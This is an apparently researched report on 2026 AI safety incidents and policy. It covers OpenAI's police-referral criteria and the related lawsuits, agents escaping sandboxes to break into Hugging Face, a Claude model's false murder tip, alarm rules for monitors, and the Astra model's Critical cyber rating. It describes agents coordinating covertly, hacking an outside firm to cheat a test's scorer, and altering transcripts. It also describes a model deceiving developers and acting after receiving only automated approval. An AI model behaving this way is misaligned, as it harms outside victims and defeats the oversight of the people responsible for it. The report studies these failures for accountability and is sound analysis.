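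According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI may already have had the looser criteria before the attack. If so, it would have referred this account to the police under the new criteria but hadn't applied them to cases it had already closed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked for that kind of check in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP. This would also show how many more cases the new criteria catch, though not how many of those users were dangerous.

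OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current escalation path. Automated tools flag an account, and trained reviewers read the messages in context and look for patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. Staff then investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The risk must still be "imminent" and "credible", but reviewers can now find that it is even if the user hasn't stated a target, means and timing. OpenAI doesn't say in the document who makes the final decision, which is the subject of the most direct accusation in the lawsuits.

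In October OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT will tell users of any age about past mass attacks, and plans to end some conversations that fixate on violence. It will also publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Eby had already asked for a national threshold at which AI companies must alert the authorities. The federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, had also already warned OpenAI that the government would make changes if the company didn't make them quickly.

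By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to Solomon in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Government experts could then at least examine the rule OpenAI had been applying in private. In September, after the report that ChatGPT had helped the user get round its safeguards, the federal government said there were "serious questions" for OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

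### The civil-liberties objection

Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against making AI companies report more of what their users write. He says a legal duty to report would encourage companies to watch private conversations more closely, and a low threshold for reporting would expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, since other technology companies carry people's emails, texts and documents. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether it followed that process.

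Geist would first require companies to publish the standards they use to escalate a case, along with yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. If the published standards are too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones.

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots doesn't settle what a company must do once its systems have detected alarming behaviour. Publishing a company's standard doesn't settle this either, because a company could openly maintain a bad one. Eby proposes a single national standard, which would also stop each company from deciding for itself how to balance its users' privacy against other people's safety.

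Geist's objection is strongest against rules that would make companies scan more conversations. It is weaker against a duty to refer cases that employees have already read and judged dangerous, because the intrusion on privacy has largely happened by then. His own test may also count against OpenAI. If a public relations team overruled the investigators, as the lawsuits allege, the process itself was at fault.

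A narrower duty might satisfy both sides better. After the February meetings, officials reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decided whether to notify the police. That would take the decision away from people with a stake in the company's reputation and let someone dismiss weak cases before police visited anyone, but it would also let more people read private messages.

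### The lawsuits

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits in April 2026. Thirty more followed in September, after OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to Eby in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then filed its own suit in California (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). By November there were 41 lawsuits, and one federal judge in San Francisco is now hearing the consolidated case.

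Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The families answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. In November the company asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument mainly concerns what ChatGPT told the user and is less relevant to what employees should have done with what they knew.

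The dispute over the duty to warn concerns Tarasoff, a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. The families say that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including this one, and that OpenAI therefore took on a similar duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the therapist's duty concerns a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person". The second argument may weaken the families' case if the messages described only types of places and no particular victims.

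Another lawsuit is closer to the precedent. A woman in California says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that its safety team reviewed chats naming the people he was targeting. But the company warned none of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. On 7 December, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the suits. The court has not yet decided whether the company owed anyone a warning.

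A ruling for the families would give companies a financial reason to call the police sooner. But if the duty begins when an employee reads an alarming conversation, companies could also reduce their liability by having employees read fewer conversations, unless the law also requires companies to look for alarming ones.

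## AI agents acting outside their tests in 2026: detection and alarm rules

Sometimes the danger comes from a company's own model rather than from a user it can ban. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May, and a security alarm had gone off two weeks before the attack, but the tests continued. Also in July, a Claude model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic told the police about it only in October.

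### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI wanted to know the limits of its models' hacking ability, so it ran them without the safeguards in customers' versions. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave one another messages in a shared service for installing software, which they also used to reach the internet.

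METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. They gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data. An unreleased research model accounted for most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers, accounted for roughly 5%, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that worked with METR on the investigation.

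### Warnings from May to July

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August dates the main signals.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
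| 4–5 July | The installation service crashed, and responders found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
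| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |

OpenAI had the important facts before the attack, but different people held them. The team in May had seen the messages and the internet access, and the responders in June had found the message board. The people in charge on 5 July apparently knew of neither discovery, so they handled the crash as an ordinary security breach. They closed the hole they had found and reported it to the software's vendor. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

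The decision on 27 June is the clearest failure to act on a signal. One plausible reason is that an agent in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, so staff can easily explain away an alarm about hacking. But the responders had also found agents communicating outside their sandboxes, which was not part of the test.

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours after the alarm to stop the first runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took administrator control of a research cluster. The investigation was reasonable in itself, but the agents kept working during it.

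None of these alarms concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The 19 July alarm was about separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, nearly a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI then shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July and stopped training and running the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version still in use and shut that down too.

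OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and when. The terms of METR's investigation excluded the company's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but METR says the company removed nothing important without a note in the text. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show why people let the tests continue. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

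### Which work OpenAI did not monitor

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. The company used them mainly on its internal coding agents and on the training of its most advanced models. It considered these the riskiest kinds of work because they combined strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The monitors did not cover every test in which a model used tools, and they were not running on these evaluations.

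A hacking test in a sandbox looks less risky by that standard, because the sandbox should keep the model away from anything sensitive. But the test measured the skill an agent needs to escape the sandbox, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Because OpenAI underestimated the danger, it also lacked the monitoring that could have corrected its estimate.

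The agents' reasoning contained unusually clear risk signals. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Others refused to take part and explained why on the message board. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, using what it had learned from its investigation. The page would also have come later than the June alarm, which people saw and investigated. Better detection would have helped only if the people who received the page had stopped the test.

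OpenAI also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can make them over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. It had left these out to measure the models' full ability. A company can justify leaving them out, but it then needs stronger monitoring and isolation to make up for the missing safeguards.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says this broke its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance.

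The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. The state accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the lawsuit targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents support the claim that other labs face the problem too. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI let the test run after 27 June, and OpenAI's own timeline gives the state useful evidence on that question. The gap between 80 and 27 is harder to interpret, because a brief, harmless lapse and a break-in may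 each count as one incident.

The state is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from them. Even so, the orders could well affect the company more than the fines.

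### Anthropic's incidents and the Philadelphia tip

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three hacking tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

That search missed a fourth case, a break-in from January. Staff came across it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The company found no other case as severe.

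Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder behaviour on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

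One of the forms was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on the tip form for an unsolved killing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

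The police said that Anthropic had not informed them for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). They added that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

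Several things probably contributed to the delay. The spam filter kept the tip from causing trouble, so no detective rang Anthropic to complain. Anthropic's first search covered only hacking tests, and even its much larger search in September was for severe cases. When a model fills in a form on a site it is allowed to visit, this looks like ordinary browsing unless someone checks whether what the model entered is true. Anthropic contacted the police only two days before it published a report on many cases. It may have been notifying people as part of preparing that report, in which case the agencies affected by the first cases had to wait for the rest.

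| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude's January break-in | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | January | 18 July |
| What was on record | Security alarms, messages and transcripts | Transcripts | An entry in the police site's spam |
| When company staff noticed | Warning signs from late May, the break-in on 20 July | August | By 7 October |
| Whom the company told | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The affected party and, on 9 September, the public | The police on 7 October, the public on 9 October |
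| What the company stopped | The test, then the model | By the end of August, any test run in which a model tries to escape | Live internet access in all internal evaluations |

OpenAI moved fastest once it understood what had happened, and Hugging Face's own announcement helped. No outsider had noticed the case behind the tip, so the police depended entirely on Anthropic to find it and tell them.

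### The 30-minute alarm rule

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced a new five-step alarm rule and a temporary slowdown in training.

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.
2. They pass anything suspicious to a series of AI investigators, each more capable and more expensive than the last. These look at the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
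3. If the concern remains, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system bringing it to light.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
5. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The stages keep the number of alarms manageable. Suppose, to use invented figures, OpenAI runs a million agents a week and ten of them are dangerous. The first detectors catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless agents, or about 10,000. No team could investigate that many in half an hour each. If the AI investigators confirm eight of the nine real cases and clear all but ten of the false ones, staff receive 18 alarms, of which eight are real. But each stage can also miss real cases, and in this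 example each misses one of the ten.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute (the computing used to run models) as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more advanced Astra models, it covers any use with tools.

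The last step reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, someone would have had to show that the alarm was false to continue the test, and the responders had already found evidence that it was real. By contrast, the Challenger engineers had to prove that the seals would fail.

If the rule had covered the alarm of 19 July, the teams would have had to clear it or pause the tests by about 12:33. The agents read the stored secrets at 14:43 and took control of the cluster about two hours later. A pause by then would have prevented most of the damage inside OpenAI, but it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

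Suppose that pausing a test costs $50,000 (C), a break-in costs $10 million (L), and a prompt pause prevents 80% of that loss (e). By the formula p > C/(eL), pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real (p) is above about 0.6%, or one in 160. After half an hour, responders can rarely be sure that the chance is lower than this unless they have found a complete and harmless explanation.

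### What could weaken the rule

**Too many false alarms.** If only one alarm in 1,000 were real, pausing for every one would cost more than it saved in this example. Staff would stop taking the alarms seriously well before false ones became that common. Uber delayed its cars' braking because the software detected so many nonexistent hazards, and a research team that keeps losing work to false alarms will want a similar delay. The deadline could make this worse, because tired staff can avoid a pause by declaring the alarm false. OpenAI could guard against this by recording why each alarm was declared false and having someone outside the three teams recheck a sample.

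**Room for exceptions.** Staff are "expected" to pause, so the rule still depends on people who may be reluctant to interrupt an important run. OpenAI is building tools to stop an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Staff could also disagree about what counts as a "false" alarm. In a hacking test, a responder could call an alarm false because the agent was only doing its task, even if it had left its sandbox to do it.

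OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July but resumed them within days, before it understood what the agents had been doing. The 30-minute rule specifies when to pause, but not what staff must know before they resume. In August, OpenAI said it would clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The rule exempts models that OpenAI judges less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company misjudged a model's abilities before the attack. Managers will also have a reason to classify work as low-risk, because monitoring more work costs more. Some signals come from people instead of monitors, as in May, when an internal team saw the agents' behaviour directly. A deadline that starts with an automated page doesn't apply to what employees notice, but OpenAI says a separate protocol will cover it.

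**Misleading records.** Research, including some by Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show its real aims, as Fortune (2026) notes. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Detectors that read internal activity may also help, since they don't depend on what the model writes. Agents may also alter the record of their actions. METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI says the tampering it found did not affect the logs its monitors read.

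### Stopping first, or cutting off the internet

Anthropic has chosen stricter defaults for its own tests. By the end of August it had a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An OpenAI agent can keep working for up to an hour after monitoring detects a concern, if the alert and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes. That delay matters because in July the agents went from one foothold at Hugging Face to administrator access across several of its systems in under 13 hours. But automatic blocking also means every false alarm ends a run, which is easier to accept for a short test than for a training run that has taken weeks.

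In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension doesn't depend on an alarm or on judging whether a particular action is dangerous. It would have prevented the Philadelphia tip, which every escape detector would probably have missed because the model had permission to be online.

Customers use Claude on the live web, and under the suspension Anthropic can learn less about how it behaves there if it tests only on copies of websites. The suspension also doesn't cover staff using Claude for their own work, which produced some of the behaviour in the October report. A company that cuts off internet access still needs an alarm in case the connection turns out to be open. In the four tests that led to break-ins, Claude was already supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI's agents began in sandboxes with no direct connection.

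## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: a pause, a release and a cancelled release

On 7 August 2026, seventeen days after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might be able to hack well-protected systems by itself. It slowed work on Astra, added safeguards, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had published a rule for models with Astra's hacking ability, but it had not published a limit for the faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1.

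### Who decides

OpenAI's frontier safety framework dates from December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of AI ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It is meant to address severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

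Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews it. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

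| Who | Authority under the framework |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the model's abilities and the remaining risk, and recommends what to do |
| OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Approves or rejects the recommendation, accepts any remaining risk, and decides whether to release |
| Board of directors | Oversees the process through its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision |

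The advisers depend on the leaders they advise, who appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. The board is the only body in the table that can overrule the chief executive. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so people inside the company could at least see a doubtful decision.

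### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each field. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

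For hacking, a model is at High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws. It is at Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits, for flaws of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without a person's help. (A zero-day exploit is a way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) It is also at Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

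In 2025, OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company must in that case "halt further development" until it has specified them. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. On 18 August, when one of its models might already have been Critical, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. Two weeks later, it rated Astra using the 2025 criteria, with their wording unchanged.

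Under another clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in a field if a rival releases a model at High or Critical in that field without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, though they need only be slightly stronger.

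OpenAI could take rivals into account without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges a release. OpenAI's public argument for releasing Astra, though, was that its safeguards were good enough.

### From the break-in to the release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI stops runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and pauses some training for two weeks |
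| 6 August | Concludes in the evening that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 7 August | Announces this and pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security |
| 18 August | Reports that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
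| 9 September | Adds a caveat about the alignment tests to the system card |
| 28 September | Confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI published its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August, less than a day after the finding. It had based the finding on several days of test results and on expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

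OpenAI reported a risk it couldn't rule out instead of waiting for proof, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The article also reports that, just beforehand, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks.

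### What the incident caused and what the threshold caused

The slowdown had two causes that are easy to confuse because they came so close together. One was a break-in at another firm by OpenAI's agents, and the other was a test result. Any company might slow down after such a break-in, so a slowdown that follows from a test result, before anyone is hurt, is much better evidence about whether written rules work.

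The break-in caused the broadest pause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training, while it strengthened its research systems. Its post of 18 August describes both the break-in and the Astra finding before mentioning the pause, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, links the pause to the break-in. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

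The timing fits. If the two weeks began on 25 July, when OpenAI stopped using the research model behind most of the attack, they were nearly over by the time of the Astra finding. Axios also reports that an OpenAI engineer told a security conference earlier in the week of 7 August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The threshold added narrower measures:

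- OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements. On 18 August it said that a significant number of these jobs were still waiting.
- It extended the monitoring behind the 30-minute alarm rule from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools.
- It encrypted the stored versions of the model, tightened access to them, and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.
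- It planned outside tests by government agencies and safety organisations, and at launch restricted who could use Astra for advanced hacking work.

The longest delay was to OpenAI's largest training run, which it held back until 28 August. OpenAI says this run was for future versions of Astra rather than the released model. It was waiting until it had set higher security and safety standards for the training environment. Both the break-in and the Astra finding gave it reason to raise those standards.

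### Whether the framework required a complete halt

OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It paused the jobs that fell short of its new security controls and let the others continue. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development as its framework required, but the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it hadn't yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. The framework calls for extreme caution and extra safeguards while developing models that may be approaching that level, and OpenAI was adding those safeguards. A complete halt would also have stopped the safety tests needed to find out what Astra could do. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

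The instruction is weak because the halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which the company can do by writing a document. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that the new standard is high enough, and the framework sets no minimum period for the halt. In this case, OpenAI was writing the standard while a nearly finished model was on hold until the standard was done.

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. It announced the rating and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post. OpenAI's main development work on the Astra family was therefore never stopped while Astra was officially Critical, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

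### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating

In biology, OpenAI had a list of tests with thresholds. One consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra got 63% right but refused many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered. This raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, but Astra was below the provisional thresholds on all four tests for Critical.

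Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The score was poor evidence of Astra's hacking ability because, as OpenAI warned, the model may have remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws published between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unreported flaws in the process.

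OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to break into them. They supervised for safety but couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

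An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical criterion refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests showed only two, so OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for keeping the model at High. It chose the stricter rating, which suggests that it treated the tests as evidence. That choice was also easier on 1 September than it would have been in early August, because OpenAI had already built most of the safeguards that the rating required.

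### The evidence that Astra was safe to release

Under the framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no figure for what is sufficient and doesn't require proof that a model is safe. According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

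OpenAI had to address two dangers. Someone might use Astra to attack others, or Astra might attack something without being asked.

**Misuse.** Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with prompts designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got through. Someone who tried eight times would succeed about half the time if attempts were independent, though real ones aren't. The test also left out the separate filters that check requests and answers in the released product. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI says that attacking models generated its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly.

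In addition to using refusals, OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Fortune, the group included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI also warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It accepted more false alarms at launch to have fewer misses, and planned to relax the settings later.

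**Unauthorised actions.** OpenAI modelled a decoy test on the July break-in. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking, and planted a second copy of the answers in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. A model that got stuck could cheat by breaking into that system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on imitations of this test, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks.

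Astra also did better in other tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had a monitor look for misconduct. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol 73 times. In one case Astra found a service's secret key while looking into duplicate notifications, and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra's rate is low, about one task in 1,600, but a million such tasks would produce more than 600 cases.

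### The UK institute's different result

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested Astra in a scenario closer to what had gone wrong that summer. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI published the findings in its system card.

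Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention the internet. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

In runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to such attacks, Astra considered the limits of its task every time. It asked for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its reasoning sometimes showed that it recognised the messages as automated.

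Astra never failed OpenAI's decoy test but failed 12% of the time in a scenario with a similar temptation. The decoy test covered two planted systems during one kind of exercise, and Astra's restraint there didn't extend to every outside target. The institute's results also suggest that stating the limits clearly is a practical safeguard, but developers and customers can't foresee every limit they need to state.

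The institute also cautioned that its 12% result is weaker evidence of real behaviour if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. In earlier incidents, though, other companies' models had mistaken real systems for simulations and attacked them. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

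### A model that is harder to read

The same doubt applies to the good results. A model may leave a decoy alone because it respects the limits of its task, or because it suspects a test. Either would produce a score of zero, so the score can't show which is true. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

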